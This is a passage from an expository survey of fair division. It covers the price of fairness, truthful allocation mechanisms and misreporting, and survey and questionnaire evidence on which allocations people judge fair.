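With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. (Alpha-fairness orders allocations in the same way, with alpha equal to 1 − *p*.)

For divisible goods, a rule guarantees proportionality if and only if *p* is at or below 0. Only *p* = 0, the product, also guarantees envy-freeness. For indivisible goods and two people, every rule with *p* at or below 0 is EF1 and Pareto optimal. With three or more people, a rule with *p* below 0 can leave someone short of their proportional share even if they received one more good.

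These results don't contradict the theorem of Celine and co-authors, because a normalised rule uses each person's value for all the goods as well as their utility from what they receive. For two people, normalised leximin guarantees EFX, a result that Eckart and colleagues credit to Plaut and Roughgarden. A mediator in a divorce can therefore choose between the egalitarian rule and the product on other grounds, provided the values are normalised. With five heirs, the choice affects how much envy is possible.

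### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the share of the maximum utilitarian welfare that is lost when the regulator imposes a fairness notion:

(maximum sum of utilities − sum under the fair allocation)/(maximum sum of utilities).

For Ann and Ben it is 5/130, or 3.8%, under proportional fairness and 10/130, or 7.7%, under the egalitarian rule. For Petra and Quinn it is a third under maximum Nash welfare and a half under the egalitarian rule.

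Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness*, asked how high it can get. Their bounds apply to any problem with a convex set of feasible utilities, which includes divisible goods with additive utilities. If everyone's maximum possible utility is the same, the bounds depend only on the number of people, *n*:

- Proportional fairness: 1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n*
- Max-min fairness: 1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)²

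*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* later lowered the bound for proportional fairness to the exact worst case. The old and new bounds are equal when *n* is a square number; otherwise, they differ most for small groups.

| Number of people | Proportional fairness, original bound | Proportional fairness, exact worst case | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
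| 100 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 96.1% |

For two people, the worst case under proportional fairness is similar to the example of Ann and Ben. One person values X at 100 and Y at 0, and the other values X at 73 and Y at 27. The utilitarian rule gives X to the first person and Y to the second, for a total value of 127. Proportional fairness moves almost a third of X to the second person, so the first gets a value of about 68 and the second about 50, for a total of 118.

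Large losses require a particular mixture of people. Suppose a research centre has ten machines, with ten time slots on each. Ten specialists each need a different machine, and value each slot on it at 10 points and all other slots at nothing. Another 90 researchers can use any machine and value every slot at 1 point. Each of the 100 people therefore values the whole set of slots at 100 points. The utilitarian rule gives every slot to the specialists, for a total of 1,000 points. Proportional fairness gives everyone one slot, for a total of 10 × 10 + 90 × 1 = 190 points, a loss of 81%, which is the worst possible for 100 people.

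The egalitarian rule does worst with a different mixture. Suppose there are 50 specialists, who each value two particular slots at 50 points apiece and want no others, and 50 people who value every slot at 1 point. The utilitarian total is 5,000. If people can share slots, the egalitarian rule gives everyone about 2 points, for a total of 196, which is 96% below the maximum. The total is so low because almost all the time goes to the people who gain least from it. Proportional fairness gives everyone one slot, for a total of 2,550, or about half the maximum.

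The bounds rise when people's maximum possible utilities differ. If two people share one divisible good, worth 100 to one of them and 1 to the other, proportional fairness and the normalised egalitarian rule both split it equally and lose 49.5% of the maximum total utility. Without normalisation, the egalitarian rule gives almost all of the good to the person who values it at 1, and loses 98%. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* shows that the loss is largest in cases like this, where one person could gain a great deal and everyone else very little.

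### The price with indivisible goods

For indivisible goods, researchers usually divide the maximum sum by the fair sum. A ratio of 8/7 means that a regulator loses an eighth of the maximum. The table gives the results for two people as losses and shows how the worst ratio grows with the number of people. All the results assume that utilities are additive and that everyone places the same value on the whole set of goods.

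| Notion | Worst loss for two people | Growth of the worst ratio with *n* |
|---|---|---|
| EF1 | 12.5% | Like √*n* |
| Maximum Nash welfare | Between 14.8% and 20% | Like *n* |
| Egalitarian rule and leximin | 33.3% | Like *n* |
| EFX | 33.3% | Unclear, since EFX may not always exist |

Most of these results come from Bei and colleagues, who left the exact ratio for EF1 open. *A Complete Landscape for the Price of Envy-Freeness* (2024) established it for two people, and Barman, Bhaskar and Shah (2020) proved in *Optimal Bounds on the Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* that it grows no faster than √*n*.

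An example from Bei and colleagues, with slightly different numbers, shows how the loss of an eighth arises. Rosa values three items at 33, 33.5 and 33.5, and Sam values them at 0, 50 and 50. The total is highest, at 133, when Rosa gets the first item and Sam gets the other two. But if we remove one of Sam's items, Rosa still prefers the other to her own, by 33.5 to 33. EF1 therefore requires Sam to give up an item to Rosa, and the total falls to 116.5.

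The slots at the research centre also show why the price of EF1 grows with the number of people. If nobody can share a slot, each of the 90 flexible researchers must have at least one. Otherwise somebody would have two or more, and a researcher with none would still envy that person after we removed one of those slots. The highest total under EF1 is therefore 190 again.

In the worst case, requiring EF1 loses less total utility than maximising Nash welfare, even though maximising Nash welfare always satisfies EF1. This is because the price of EF1 measures the loss under the EF1 allocation with the highest total utility. A regulator who cares about total utility and only wants to limit envy could therefore do better by maximising total utility subject to EF1 than by maximising Nash welfare.

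EF1 alone does not guarantee any level of efficiency. Suppose one person wants only a violin and another wants only a bicycle. Giving each of them the wrong item satisfies EF1, because removing the single item from either bundle ends the envy, but the total utility is zero. Bei and colleagues define the strong price of fairness as the largest possible ratio of the maximum total utility to the total utility of the worst fair allocation. This ratio is infinite for EF1 but grows only linearly with the number of people, *n*, for maximum Nash welfare.

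The welfare lost to fairness also depends on how the regulator measures welfare. Lim and colleagues studied EFX where there are at most three more goods than people, which guarantees that an EFX allocation exists. The worst ratio can grow in proportion to the number of people when welfare is the sum of utilities, but when welfare is the geometric mean, the ratio approaches 1, meaning no loss, as the number of people grows.

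### From the worst case to a typical market

The bounds for 100 people are a poor guide to the loss in a typical market of that size. Suppose 50 people have Ann's values and 50 have Ben's, and they share 50 units of X and 50 of Y. Proportional fairness gives each person what it gave Ann or Ben, so the loss is still 3.8%, although the bound has risen from 6.7% to 81%. If all 100 people have identical additive utilities, every division of the goods has the same total utility, so fairness causes no loss. There is also no loss if everyone wants something different.

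How close a market comes to the worst case depends on how much people's values differ and whether they want the same goods. At the research centre, the worst case arises only with exactly the right number of specialists, each wanting a different machine, and a large majority who gain a tenth as much from each slot. A regulator who knows only the number of participants can't tell whether a market is anything like this.

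Some of the worst cases for indivisible goods also need an implausible number of items. In *The price of fairness for a small number of indivisible items* (2014), Sascha Kurz studies exact envy-freeness, counting only problems where an envy-free allocation exists. In the best known examples of high losses, the number of items grows with the square of the number of people, so 100 people would need about 10,000 items. Kurz suggests that smaller numbers are more reasonable in practice, and Bei and colleagues report that losses fall significantly when the number of items is limited.

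Studies of particular systems are more informative. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* cites work by John Dickerson and co-authors showing that fairness reduces efficiency only a little in the standard model of kidney exchange, where patients swap incompatible donors. It also cites a study of heart transplants in the United States, in which proportional fairness reduced efficiency less than max-min fairness did, as the general bounds would suggest.

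A regulator with reasonable estimates of people's utilities can calculate the loss from fairness directly by solving the problem once for each rule. Without such estimates, the bounds still give a maximum for the loss, but only if their assumptions hold. Bertsimas and colleagues warn that the loss can be arbitrarily large when the set of feasible utilities is not convex.

The comparison also assumes that the utilitarian optimum could be put into practice. At the research centre, it would leave 90 of the 100 people with nothing, and they might well refuse to take part. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a similar problem in American air traffic control. Researchers had proposed many schedules that would greatly reduce the total cost of delays, but most were never adopted, apparently because some airlines would have lost out. If participants can block the utilitarian plan, the regulator can't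 count on getting its utility, so the price of fairness overstates what the regulator gives up.

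## Theory: what happens when participants misreport their values

All the rules described so far depend on people's values, which a regulator usually has to ask them to report. Participants can often get more by misreporting, so an allocation that is fair according to the reports may not be fair according to the true values.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have to divide 100 points between X and Y. Ben honestly reports 90 and 10. Ann's true values are 60 and 40, but she reports just under 90 for X and just over 10 for Y. She still appears to care more about Y than Ben does, so she gets all of it. But Y now seems to be worth only about 10 to her, so she gets a bigger share of X to make up for it. Under the egalitarian rule,

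10 + 90*t* = 90(1 − *t*), which gives *t* = 4/9.

Proportional fairness gives her the same share. The two reported utilities always add up to 100, so their product is largest when they are equal.

| Rule | Ann's true utility if honest | Ann's true utility if she lies | Ben's utility if Ann is honest | Ben's utility if Ann lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 60 | 66.7 | 60 | 50 |
| Proportionally fair | 50 | 66.7 | 75 | 50 |

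The result is neither egalitarian nor proportionally fair by the true values, but it is still envy-free. Whether Ben envies Ann depends only on his own values, so if a rule is envy-free according to the reports, no honest participant envies anyone, whatever the others report.

Ann needs to know Ben's values quite accurately. If she exaggerated too much and reported 91 for X and 9 for Y, she would appear to care more about X than Ben does. She would then get about five ninths of X and none of Y, which is worth only 33 to her.

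Ben can't gain by lying under proportional fairness, but he can under the egalitarian rule. If he reports just over 60 for X and just under 40 for Y while Ann is honest, his utility rises from 60 to 75. If they both lie, each reporting nearly the other's true values, the rule gives Ann two thirds of X and gives Ben the rest of X and all of Y. Each then has a true utility of 40, less than they would get by splitting both goods in half.

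Without the fixed total of 100 points, Ann could also tell an egalitarian regulator that X is worth 6 to her and Y is worth 4. The regulator would then give her Y and 90% of X to bring her reported welfare up to Ben's.

### Truthful rules

A rule is truthful, or strategyproof, if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Sun and Chen (2024), in *Randomized Strategyproof Mechanisms with Best of Both Worlds Fairness and Efficiency*, give the standard definition. If *M* is the rule, *vᵢ* is person *i*'s true values, *v*′*ᵢ* is any other report and *v*₋*ᵢ* is what everyone else reports, then

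*uᵢ*(*M*(*vᵢ*, *v*₋*ᵢ*)) ≥ *uᵢ*(*M*(*v*′*ᵢ*, *v*₋*ᵢ*)).

This has to hold whatever the others report, so an honest person doesn't need to guess what they will do.

Truthfulness alone is easy to achieve. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026) offers the trivial example of a rule that ignores the reports and gives everyone 1/*n* of each item. But an equal split wastes the gains from trade. It is harder to design a rule that uses people's reports without rewarding false ones.

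### The partial allocation mechanism

No truthful rule without payments can always produce the proportionally fair allocation. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, designed a truthful rule that approximates it for divisible goods. Their partial allocation mechanism has three steps:

1. Compute the proportionally fair allocation from the reports.
2. For each person, compute the proportionally fair allocation that the others would have if that person were absent.
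3. Give each person only a fraction of their bundle from step 1 and withhold the rest. The fraction is the product of the others' utilities in step 1 divided by the product of their utilities in step 2.

The more a participant's presence harms the others, the smaller the fraction of their own bundle they keep. Ben's utility is 75 in the proportionally fair allocation and would be 100 without Ann, so Ann keeps three quarters of her bundle. Ann's utility is 50 and would be 100 without Ben, so Ben keeps half of his. Both end up with a utility of 37.5.

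Ann can't gain by lying. Her final utility is her true utility from the bundle in step 1, multiplied by Ben's reported utility and divided by 100. She can't affect the 100, because that is what Ben would have without her. She therefore does best when the product of her true utility and Ben's reported utility is as large as possible, and the rule maximises that product when she reports honestly. Her earlier lie would give her 66.7 × 50/100 = 33.3, which is less than the 37.5 she gets from an honest report.

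The mechanism guarantees everyone at least 1/e, or about 37%, of their proportionally fair utility. The proof uses the definition of proportional fairness. If Ann leaves, she loses 100% of her utility, so the others' percentage gains can add up to at most 100%. Their utilities grow by the largest combined factor when each of the *n* − 1 others gains equally, and that factor is

(1 + 1/(*n* − 1))^(*n* − 1).

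This is 2 for two people and approaches e, about 2.72, as the group grows. Ann therefore keeps at least half her bundle in a group of two, and more than 1/e of it in a group of any size.

The mechanism can waste a large share of the goods. In the example, the regulator withholds 11/24 of X and a quarter of Y, and Ann and Ben would both do better with half of each good. With many people and a single divisible good, the mechanism discards almost 63% of it, although an equal split is truthful and wastes nothing. The mechanism wastes less when people want different things. If Ann valued Y at 90 and X at 10, she and Ben would each get 90% of their favourite good, for a utility of 81.

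Cole and co-authors also prove that no truthful rule for *n* people can guarantee everyone more than (*n* + 1)/(2*n*) of their proportionally fair utility, which is three quarters for two people and approaches a half for large groups. Higher guarantees are possible in special cases. In *Truthfulness, Proportional Fairness, and Efficiency* (2018), they describe a truthful rule for two people and two goods that guarantees each person about 83%. Another of their mechanisms works well when many people compete for each good. If every good would cost at least ten people's whole budgets in the equal-budget market, each person gets at least 10/11 of their proportionally fair utility.

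### Egalitarian welfare and random assignment

The known guarantees for the egalitarian rule are much weaker. *Egalitarianism of Random Assignment Mechanisms* (Aziz, Chen and colleagues, 2015) studies lotteries for indivisible objects. It measures each person's expected utility as a fraction of the value that person places on all the objects, then divides the lowest fraction by the best possible lowest fraction. In the worst case, this ratio falls at least as fast as 1/*n*^(1/5) for any rule that is truthful or envy-free, where *n* is the number of people.

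The obstacle is that the egalitarian rule gives large shares to people who gain little from them. In an example of the kind used in the proof, ten people want only a certain painting. An eleventh, Walt, places 1/90 of his total value on it and the rest on a prize that more than 10,000 people want. Walt has almost no chance of the prize, so the egalitarian rule gives him a 90% chance of the painting and the other ten a 1% chance each. Each of these eleven people then has an expected value of about 1% of their total.

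The ten would envy Walt if he had a better chance of getting the painting than they did, so an envy-free rule can give him at most a 1/11 chance. The same limit applies to a truthful rule that treats identical people alike. If Walt wanted only the painting, he would be one of eleven identical people and would get at most a 1/11 chance. Reporting his actual values can't get him a better chance, because then he would gain by falsely reporting those values when he wanted only the painting. If 10,000 people are in Walt's position, each with a different painting and ten different rivals, at least one of them ends up with about 0.1% of their total value instead of 1%.

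Two well-known lotteries do even worse, with a ratio that falls like 1/*n*. In random serial dictatorship, which is truthful, people choose in a random order. In the probabilistic serial rule, which is envy-free but not truthful, everyone accumulates probability of their favourite remaining object at the same speed. Suppose 100 people all like the same house best. One of them wants no other house, while each of the others likes a second house almost as much, and nobody else wants that second house. Because both rules use only people's rankings, they give everyone a 1% chance of the favourite house. Giving it to the person who wants no other house would leave everyone with almost half their total value or more.

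The simulations by Aziz and colleagues gave far better results. The simulations covered every case with two to six people, three or four objects and two standard ways of turning rankings into utilities. The best envy-free lottery always achieved at least 87% of the egalitarian optimum. These groups are small and the utilities artificial, but a regulator with a small allocation problem shouldn't reject envy-freeness because of the worst case.

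### What payments can do

If participants can pay, the regulator can use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each of them for the harm they do to the others. It makes truthful reporting optimal and maximises the sum of utilities. Suppose each of Ann's and Ben's points is worth a dollar. Ann gets Y and pays $10, because Ben would have 100 points without her and has 90 with her. Ben gets X and pays $60. Each gains a net $30, and the regulator has $70 to spend on something else.

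Cole and colleagues show that the partial allocation mechanism applies the same idea to the logarithms of utilities, but withholds goods instead of charging money. Charging money is better where possible, because nobody benefits from the withheld goods.

VCG works because the regulator maximises a sum, so a payment can align each person's interest with the regulator's. Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Allocation*, point out that this breaks down for fairer objectives. They find that, under certain conditions, suitable taxes still exist if the objective isn't too far from the plain sum. That may be enough for a regulator who wants a mildly fairer allocation, but the egalitarian rule is too far from the sum for the result to cover it.

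Kurashita and Sakai (2026), in *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems*, study a related notion of equality, which requires a reference bundle, such as a licence at a certain price, that everyone finds as good as what they get. Suppose a regulator has two licences, and four companies value a licence at 10, 8, 5 and 3. If the rule must also be truthful, pay no subsidies and leave nobody worse off than if they hadn't taken part, it can't issue either licence. Envy-freeness is much easier to achieve, because the regulator can sell the licences to the two highest bidders at the third-highest bid, 5. This rule is truthful, and no company would rather have another's outcome.

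### What lotteries can do

Bu and Tao (2024) note in *Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods* that when goods are indivisible and there are no payments, no truthful rule without a lottery can guarantee to limit envy to any fixed number of goods, even with two people.

If a rule uses a lottery, it can meet a weaker requirement, that honesty maximises each person's expected utility. For two people, Bu and Tao give a rule that meets this requirement and produces an EF1 allocation in every draw. Each person has a half chance of getting each good, so their expected utility is the same whatever they report. The reports affect only which goods are bundled together. People therefore have no reason to lie, but their only reason to answer carefully is to avoid an unlucky draw. For three people, Bu and Tao guarantee only that envy disappears after adding one good to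 the envious person's bundle and removing one from the envied person's.

A regulator can also promise each person a minimum. The maximin share is the most someone could guarantee themselves if they divided the goods into *n* bundles, one for each person, and received the worst one. Cut-and-choose gives two people their full maximin shares, but the cutter can gain by using what she knows about the other's tastes. *On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation* (Babaioff and Frosh, 2026) proves that truthful lotteries can guarantee two people only two thirds of their maximin shares. For larger groups they can guarantee at most nine tenths, and the best known truthful rule for groups of any size guarantees a sixth.

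### How much one person can gain

A regulator could accept a rule that people can manipulate and ask how much they could gain by lying. Under proportional fairness with additive utilities and divisible goods, nobody can more than double their true utility by lying, as Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) report in *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division*. Ann's lie raised her utility by a third. The same limit applies to the probabilistic serial rule and to taking turns choosing indivisible goods.

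Proportional fairness is the most resistant of the three to collusion. Huang and co-authors prove that no group, however large, can more than double the utility of all its members. Under the other two rules, *c* colluding people could each multiply their utility by up to *c* + 1.

### Why large markets help some rules and not others

In a large market, one person's report has little effect on prices. Suppose five people have Ann's values, five have Ben's, and they share five units of each good. Under proportional fairness, the prices are again 1.2 for X and 0.8 for Y. If one person with Ann's values lies, the other four adjust what they buy and the prices stay the same. The liar's bundle still costs one token, and no bundle at that cost is worth more than 50 to her, so her gain from lying falls from a third to zero.

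Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova (2026), in *Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment*, give a general reason why envy-freeness discourages misreporting. When one person can't affect the overall outcome, a false report only gets them a bundle meant for someone else, and if the allocation is envy-free, they don't prefer that bundle to their own.

The egalitarian rule lacks this protection, even with normalised values. Suppose 50 people have Ann's values, 50 have Ben's, and they share 50 units of each good. If everyone is honest, each has a utility of 60. If one of the Bens instead reports just over 60 for X and just under 40 for Y, the rule has to give him almost a whole unit of X to bring his reported utility up to everyone else's, and his true utility rises to almost 90. With just one Ann and one Ben, the same lie raised his utility only to 75. Even in a large market, he gains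 by imitating someone he would envy.

Large-market results are therefore a good reason to prefer proportional fairness to the egalitarian rule when thousands of people take part and the regulator can't check their values. They are of little use in a spectrum allocation with four telephone companies. Many are also approximate, or hold only on average over what other participants might report, as with "strategy-proofness in the large", which *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact* (2019) applies to equal-budget markets.

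In smaller markets, a regulator may do better by asking people only which goods they want. If each good is worth either 1 or 0 to each person, maximising Nash welfare with a suitable tie-breaking rule is truthful, according to Sun and Chen. Computing jobs often need processors and memory in fixed proportions. Cole and colleagues note that for such jobs dominant resource fairness, a version of the egalitarian approach, is truthful, while proportional fairness is not.

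## Questionnaires: which allocations impartial judges call fair

Theorists can prove what each rule guarantees, but a regulator may also want to know which divisions people consider fair. People with a stake in the outcome may prefer whatever benefits them, so researchers often ask impartial judges, who gain nothing from their answers. The researchers describe some goods, say what each good is worth to several hypothetical people, and ask the judges for the fairest division.

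### The same numbers as needs, tastes and beliefs

In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked Hebrew University applicants such questions at the end of their entrance examination. Each applicant saw one problem and had five minutes to choose from a list of divisions or suggest another.

In the first problem, Jones and Smith share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, which they want only for a certain vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados. Smith's body gets 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. It makes sense to give Smith all the avocados, so the remaining question is how many grapefruit Jones should get. If Jones gets *g* grapefruit, he gets 100*g* milligrams and Smith gets 50(24 − *g*).

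The egalitarian rule sets *g* = 8, which gives Jones and Smith 800 milligrams each. The utilitarian rule and proportional fairness both set *g* = 12, which gives Jones 1,200 and Smith 600. Among 163 applicants, 82% chose the egalitarian division and 2% chose *g* = 12. Two groups of economists and graduate students, one in the United States and one in Israel, gave almost identical answers.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel then varied the story. In one version, Smith gets only 20 milligrams from each fruit. In another, the numbers describe tastes: Jones would pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and never buys avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents (or 20 cents) a pound for either. In a third, the numbers describe beliefs about how much of the vitamin the fruits contain, and nobody knows the true amounts. A dash means the division was not on the list.

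| Grapefruit for Jones | Needs, Smith at 50 | Needs, Smith at 20 | Tastes, Smith at 50 | Tastes, Smith at 20 | Beliefs, Smith at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2% | 3% | 35% | 47% | 7% |
| 9 | 8% | – | 24% | – | 4% |
| 8 | 82% | 7% | 28% | 28% | 51% |
| 6 | 0% | 4% | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| 4 | – | 82% | – | 6% | – |
| 6, with 6 avocados | 8% | 4% | 9% | 12% | 34% |

The two columns on needs test scale invariance, because the only difference between them is that Smith's numbers are multiplied by 0.4. Proportional fairness still gives Jones 12 grapefruit, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule still gives him 8. The egalitarian rule now gives him 4, so that he and Smith each get 400 milligrams, and 82% of the judges agreed with this division. Those judges accepted that Jones would envy Smith, whose 8 grapefruit would give Jones twice as much of the vitamin as his own 4.

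Support for equal amounts of the vitamin fell when Smith got only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit. Equal amounts would then have left Jones with 2 grapefruit, and only 38% of 52 judges chose that division. Another 27% gave Jones half the grapefruit. The egalitarian rule loses support when one person needs far more than others to benefit equally, as in the example of the tenth patient.

When Jones and Smith differed in their tastes, no division won a majority. When Smith's number fell from 50 to 20, the share of judges choosing the egalitarian division fell from 28% to 6%. People seem willing to compensate someone for a poor metabolism but not for a lack of enthusiasm. When Jones and Smith differed in their beliefs, a third of the judges split both fruits equally, although both men would have preferred to trade.

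Bar-Hillel (1992), in *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, reports the same contrast, finding that people give more to those who need more of a good to get the same benefit, but also to those who enjoy it more. In real problems, however, a regulator can't tell needs from tastes using utility functions alone. A household that wants a lot of water, for example, may have a patient on dialysis or a large lawn.

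Even when all the numbers describe needs, they may not determine which allocation judges call fair. In another problem, Jones needs a vitamin found only in grapefruit, and has to eat half an avocado with each grapefruit to absorb it. Smith needs a vitamin found only in avocados. The pairs of vitamin amounts they can reach are the same as in the first problem, so any rule that depends only on utilities must choose the same pair in both. But just 37% of 110 judges chose 800 milligrams each, while 38% chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith, possibly because the two compete only for the avocados and this option gives them six each.

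### Ten problems for students in Bonn

In *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, Herreiner and Puppe (2007) asked 267 students at the University of Bonn to judge how indivisible goods should be divided among hypothetical people. The students fell into three groups: 158 in the early years of an economics degree, 51 in law, and 58 advanced economics students taking a course on theories of justice. The questionnaire had ten problems, but the law students got only eight. Students could propose any division and could also throw goods away. Each hypothetical person's values add up to 100, so the utilities are normalised.

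In Problem 1, one person values good A at 49 and good B at 46, and the other values them at 47 and 48. Both value good C at 5. If each gets whichever of A and B they prefer, their utilities are 49 and 48. Giving C to the second person would raise the 48 to 53 without lowering the first person's utility, but the first person would then envy the second, because they value B and C together at 51 and A at 49. Only 23.2% of the students gave C to the second person, while 70.4% threw it away, even though the division that gives it to the second person is EF1, since the envy disappears if C is ignored.

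Problem 4 has three people and a spare good worth 7 to each. Again, 64.4% threw it away, which left utilities of 32, 33 and 32, so most students tolerated a difference of one point but not of seven. Another 16.5% chose a division that gives everyone exactly 31, and slightly more than 10% gave the good to somebody. A regulator shouldn't rely too heavily on this result, because people might be more hesitant to discard a dose of medicine than a hypothetical good called C.

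### Problem 2 in detail

Problem 2 separates the notions better than most. Its three people, here called Tom, Uma and Vera, share four goods.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 5 | 47 | 45 | 3 |
| Uma | 45 | 5 | 48 | 2 |
| Vera | 23 | 25 | 32 | 20 |

These were the four most popular divisions:

| Tom / Uma / Vera | Utilities | Sum | Product | Who envies? | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
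| C / A / B and D | 45, 45, 45 | 135 | 91,125 | Tom and Uma | 26.2% |
| B / C / A and D | 47, 48, 43 | 138 | 97,008 | Nobody | 26.2% |
| B / A / C and D | 47, 45, 52 | 144 | 109,980 | Tom and Uma | 12.7% |
| B / A and C / D | 47, 93, 20 | 160 | 87,420 | Tom and Vera | 9.0% |

Leximin and maximum Nash welfare both select the division that gives Tom 47 points, Uma 45 and Vera 52. Tom and Vera can reach it from the equal division by swapping B and C, which gives Tom 2 more points and Vera 7 more and leaves Uma with the same number. Yet twice as many students chose the equal division as chose this one. As many students chose the envy-free division as the equal one, though it leaves Vera with 43 points, less than anyone gets in the other two divisions.

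Some students may have missed the third division, since each good can go to one of three people or be thrown away, which makes 256 possibilities. The students' written explanations mostly described a procedure, usually giving each person their favourite good. In Problem 2, Tom likes B best, and Uma and Vera both like C best. Giving B to Tom, C to Uma, who values it more than Vera does, and the rest to Vera produces the envy-free division. A student could therefore choose this division without thinking about envy.

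The choice also varied with the students' field of study. Among students who picked one of the two most popular divisions, 68% of law students preferred the envy-free one, compared with 46% of economics students. Having studied theories of justice made no significant difference.

### Equality is not the egalitarian rule

In all seven of the Bonn questionnaire's problems without money, leximin and maximum Nash welfare give the same divisions. The answers therefore show how both rules compare with plain equality of utilities, but not whether people prefer one rule to the other.

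| Problem | Equal division | Chosen by | Leximin and maximum Nash welfare | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45, 45, 45 | 26.2% | 47, 45, 52 | 12.7% |
| 5 | 45, 45, 45 | 9.3% | 52, 48, 51 | 50.0% |
| 6 | 45, 45, 45 | 32.6% | 48, 60, 52 | 28.1% |
| 9 | 43, 43, 43 | 30.0% | 60, 54, 49 | 34.1% |

In Problems 5, 6 and 9, everyone would be better off under the division on the right, which is also envy-free. In Problem 5, the gap between the best-off and the worst-off is only 4 points under this division, and half the students chose it. In Problem 6 the gap is 12, and more students chose equality, even though the worst-off person gets 3 fewer points that way, so these students were not following the egalitarian rule. Herreiner and Puppe, who had also run bargaining experiments, think people start from an equal division and accept an improvement on it if the resulting inequality is small.

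Adding a small amount of money changed the students' choices. Problem 8 is Problem 6 with 7 units of money to distribute, each worth one point to anyone. Now 32.2% of the students chose the division of goods with utilities of 48, 60 and 52, and 22.5% chose the equal one. The money was not enough to close the gap, but most students who chose the unequal division gave more of the money to the people with lower utilities. A regulator might also win support for an efficient but unequal allocation by adding fairly modest compensation.

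In Problem 9, students had to imagine being the person who would get 60 points instead of 43. Their answers did not differ significantly from those to Problem 6.

### How much envy matters

Problem 3 is the cleanest test of envy-freeness because two of its divisions give the same utilities, 40, 52 and 52, so every welfare function ranks them equally. In one division, the person with 40 would get 55 from somebody else's bundle, while in the other nobody envies anyone. Of the 216 students who saw the problem, 27.8% chose the envy-free division and 12.5% chose the one with envy.

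Envy-freeness had much less support when it conflicted with equality. In Problem 7, most students gave each of three people one good, which produced utilities of 45, 40 and 45 and left 5 units of money to allocate. Giving the money to the second person makes all three utilities equal, but the third person still envies the first. Giving it to the third person ends the envy, but the utilities are then 45, 40 and 50. Of the 223 students who divided the goods this way, 65.9% used all the money to equalise utilities and 15.2% used it to end the envy. These students seem to have treated envy-freeness more as a tie-breaker than as a main goal.

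Language models may not be good substitutes for human judges here. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested four models from 2024 on the Bonn problems. The models often chose envy-free divisions but rarely chose equal ones for the sake of equality.

### The product against the sum

Few researchers have tested proportional fairness directly. When Moore, Choi and Levine wrote *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), they knew of only one earlier study that compared people's responses to the product and the sum of utilities. They asked American adults online to imagine that a health department was considering three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size, and to choose the "best compromise". For example, a proposal might cut the waiting time for an appointment by a different number of days for each group.

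When the two rules gave different results, 116 of 216 answers (54%) matched the product and 37 (17%) matched the sum. In three other versions, participants also saw charts of the proposals, and 67% to 76% of answers matched the product.

This is strong evidence against the plain sum, but weaker evidence for the product. Every benefit in these scenarios was 1, 51 or 101. Leaving ties aside, the sum and the product can rank proposals differently only when one proposal gives two groups 101 and the third group 1, while another gives every group 51. The first has the higher sum, 203 against 153, and the second has the higher product, 132,651 against 10,201. The second is also perfectly equal and would be chosen under the egalitarian rule. Someone who picked it may have cared only about equality, or about the group that would otherwise get almost nothing.

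Moore and colleagues found the same tendency with random numbers from 1 to 101. They also report that when the allocation that maximized the product differed from the egalitarian one, participants strongly preferred the former. This is better support for proportional fairness. It doesn't fit easily with the first grapefruit problem, where 82% chose the egalitarian division and 2% the proportionally fair one, but a cheaper medical visit may seem a less pressing need than a vitamin.

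Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, provide further evidence against the sum. They asked a representative sample of 300 people in the UK about uncertain levels of life satisfaction, for themselves and for others. The participants disliked inequality in society more than risk to themselves, and political alignment made no difference. This is a problem for Harsanyi's argument as a description of how people think, because people who judged a society as a gamble over their own place in it would dislike inequality exactly as much as risk.

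### Where the inequality came from

Judges also care how an inequality arose, which all three notions leave out. The largest study of this is *Fairness Across the World*, with more than 65,000 participants in 60 countries. *Fairness across the world* (2020), an early presentation of the project, describes the task. Two workers had done a job online, and one was due to get $6 and the other nothing. A participant in the Gallup World Poll then decided whether to redistribute the money. Earnings depended on luck in one version and on performance in another, and in a third redistribution had a cost.

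If each dollar is worth the same to both workers, the egalitarian rule, proportional fairness and envy-freeness all recommend $3 each, whether luck or performance caused the inequality. Many participants disagreed. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) found that the source of the inequality affected people's willingness to accept it much more than the cost of redistribution did. Countries differed mostly over whether inequality due to luck is fair. The meritocratic view, which accepts inequality from performance but not from luck, was most common in the West. In many countries, though, substantial numbers of people accepted both kinds of inequality or neither. An earlier report, *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022), notes that richer countries are more meritocratic, as are richer people within them.

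Merit and need can also favor different allocations. In *From principles to practice*, Gilgen and Zangger (2025) asked a representative sample in Switzerland to divide a fixed sum among three hypothetical hospital employees. Occupation and dedication to the job influenced the division most, but respondents also considered needs such as having dependent children. Respondents with higher incomes divided the money less equally.

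For a regulator, this means two companies may agree on every utility and still disagree about what is fair. If one operator built its customer base through good service and the other inherited its customers from a state monopoly, many people would not treat their claims to new spectrum as equal. Weighted versions of proportional fairness and envy-freeness can reflect this difference.

### Hypothetical answers and real pay

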